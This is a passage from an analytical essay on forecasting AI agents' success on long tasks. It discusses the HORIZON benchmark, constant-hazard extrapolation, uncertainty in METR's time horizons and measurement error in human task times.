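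Computing a recursion from two lists isn't agent work, and both models are small. We don't know whether longer agent tasks also start with longer or more demanding inputs, such as a larger codebase. Benchmark designers could find out by giving tasks of different lengths the same opening steps and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

### Agent tasks made longer on purpose

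Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened agent tasks under more realistic conditions in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They added necessary steps to the database and operating system tasks, such as another filter or permission check, and joined several independent tasks into one for websites and robots. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet three times at each level of task length.

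In all four domains, success held steady or fell gradually over the first extensions and then dropped sharply. With a constant hazard per subtask, the biggest loss would come at the start. At 90% success per subtask, for example, overall success would go from 90% to 81%, 73% and 66%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can't explain the late drop either, since mixing makes the failure rate appear to fall. The agents must have failed more often per subtask in the longer tasks. We can't tell from HORIZON's success rates whether the later subtasks were harder or whether the extra length made the early ones harder too, as it did in Zhao's test.

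The drop came after very few extensions for website tasks and much later for database and operating system tasks. Part of this difference may come from how Wang and colleagues lengthened the tasks. METR wouldn't count several independent jobs as one long task, just as it wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task.

A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with a person's on 40 runs. It attributed 72.5% of the failures to problems during the run, including bad plans, misread instructions and accumulated errors. The rest involved memory limits, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. In one web task, an agent set a filter for new products but put a refurbished one in the cart many pages later. A one-step test has no equivalent of this error, since the constraint is usually recent.

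### Tasks longer than any tested

These results limit what we can infer about longer tasks. At twice the 50% horizon, the three curves in the earlier table predict success rates of 25%, 35% and 36%. At ten times the horizon, the predicted rates range from 0.1% to 13.7%, and data from the tested range can't show which is closest to the true rate.

Uncertainty about the horizon itself can matter even more. With a constant hazard, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 0.1% chance of success on a 120-hour task (three working weeks) if its 50% horizon were 12 hours, and a 28% chance if it were 66 hours, the top of METR's interval.

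Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. An agent's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty levels off again or rises more steeply beyond the longest tested tasks, a curve fitted to the tested tasks would not show it.

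The human times are rough. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend across models is more reliable than any single horizon. But the trend in the 50% horizon doesn't show how one model's success rate falls on tasks ten times as long.

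Time horizons may differ even more on work outside the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's METR figures were converted from a general capability index, not measured directly, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

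The success rate on short tasks is more useful as an upper limit on the rate for long ones. If a long task begins with the same work as a short one, and an error in that work can't be repaired, an agent should succeed on the long task no more often than on the short one, unless the added length makes the opening work easier. The limit held in Zhao's test, but the actual success rate was far below it.

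Forecasts are more reliable when an evaluator can split a long task into parts of a tested length, with a check and a fresh start after each. The pⁿ formula then gives a reasonable estimate, provided the checks catch every error and the later parts are no harder than those tested.
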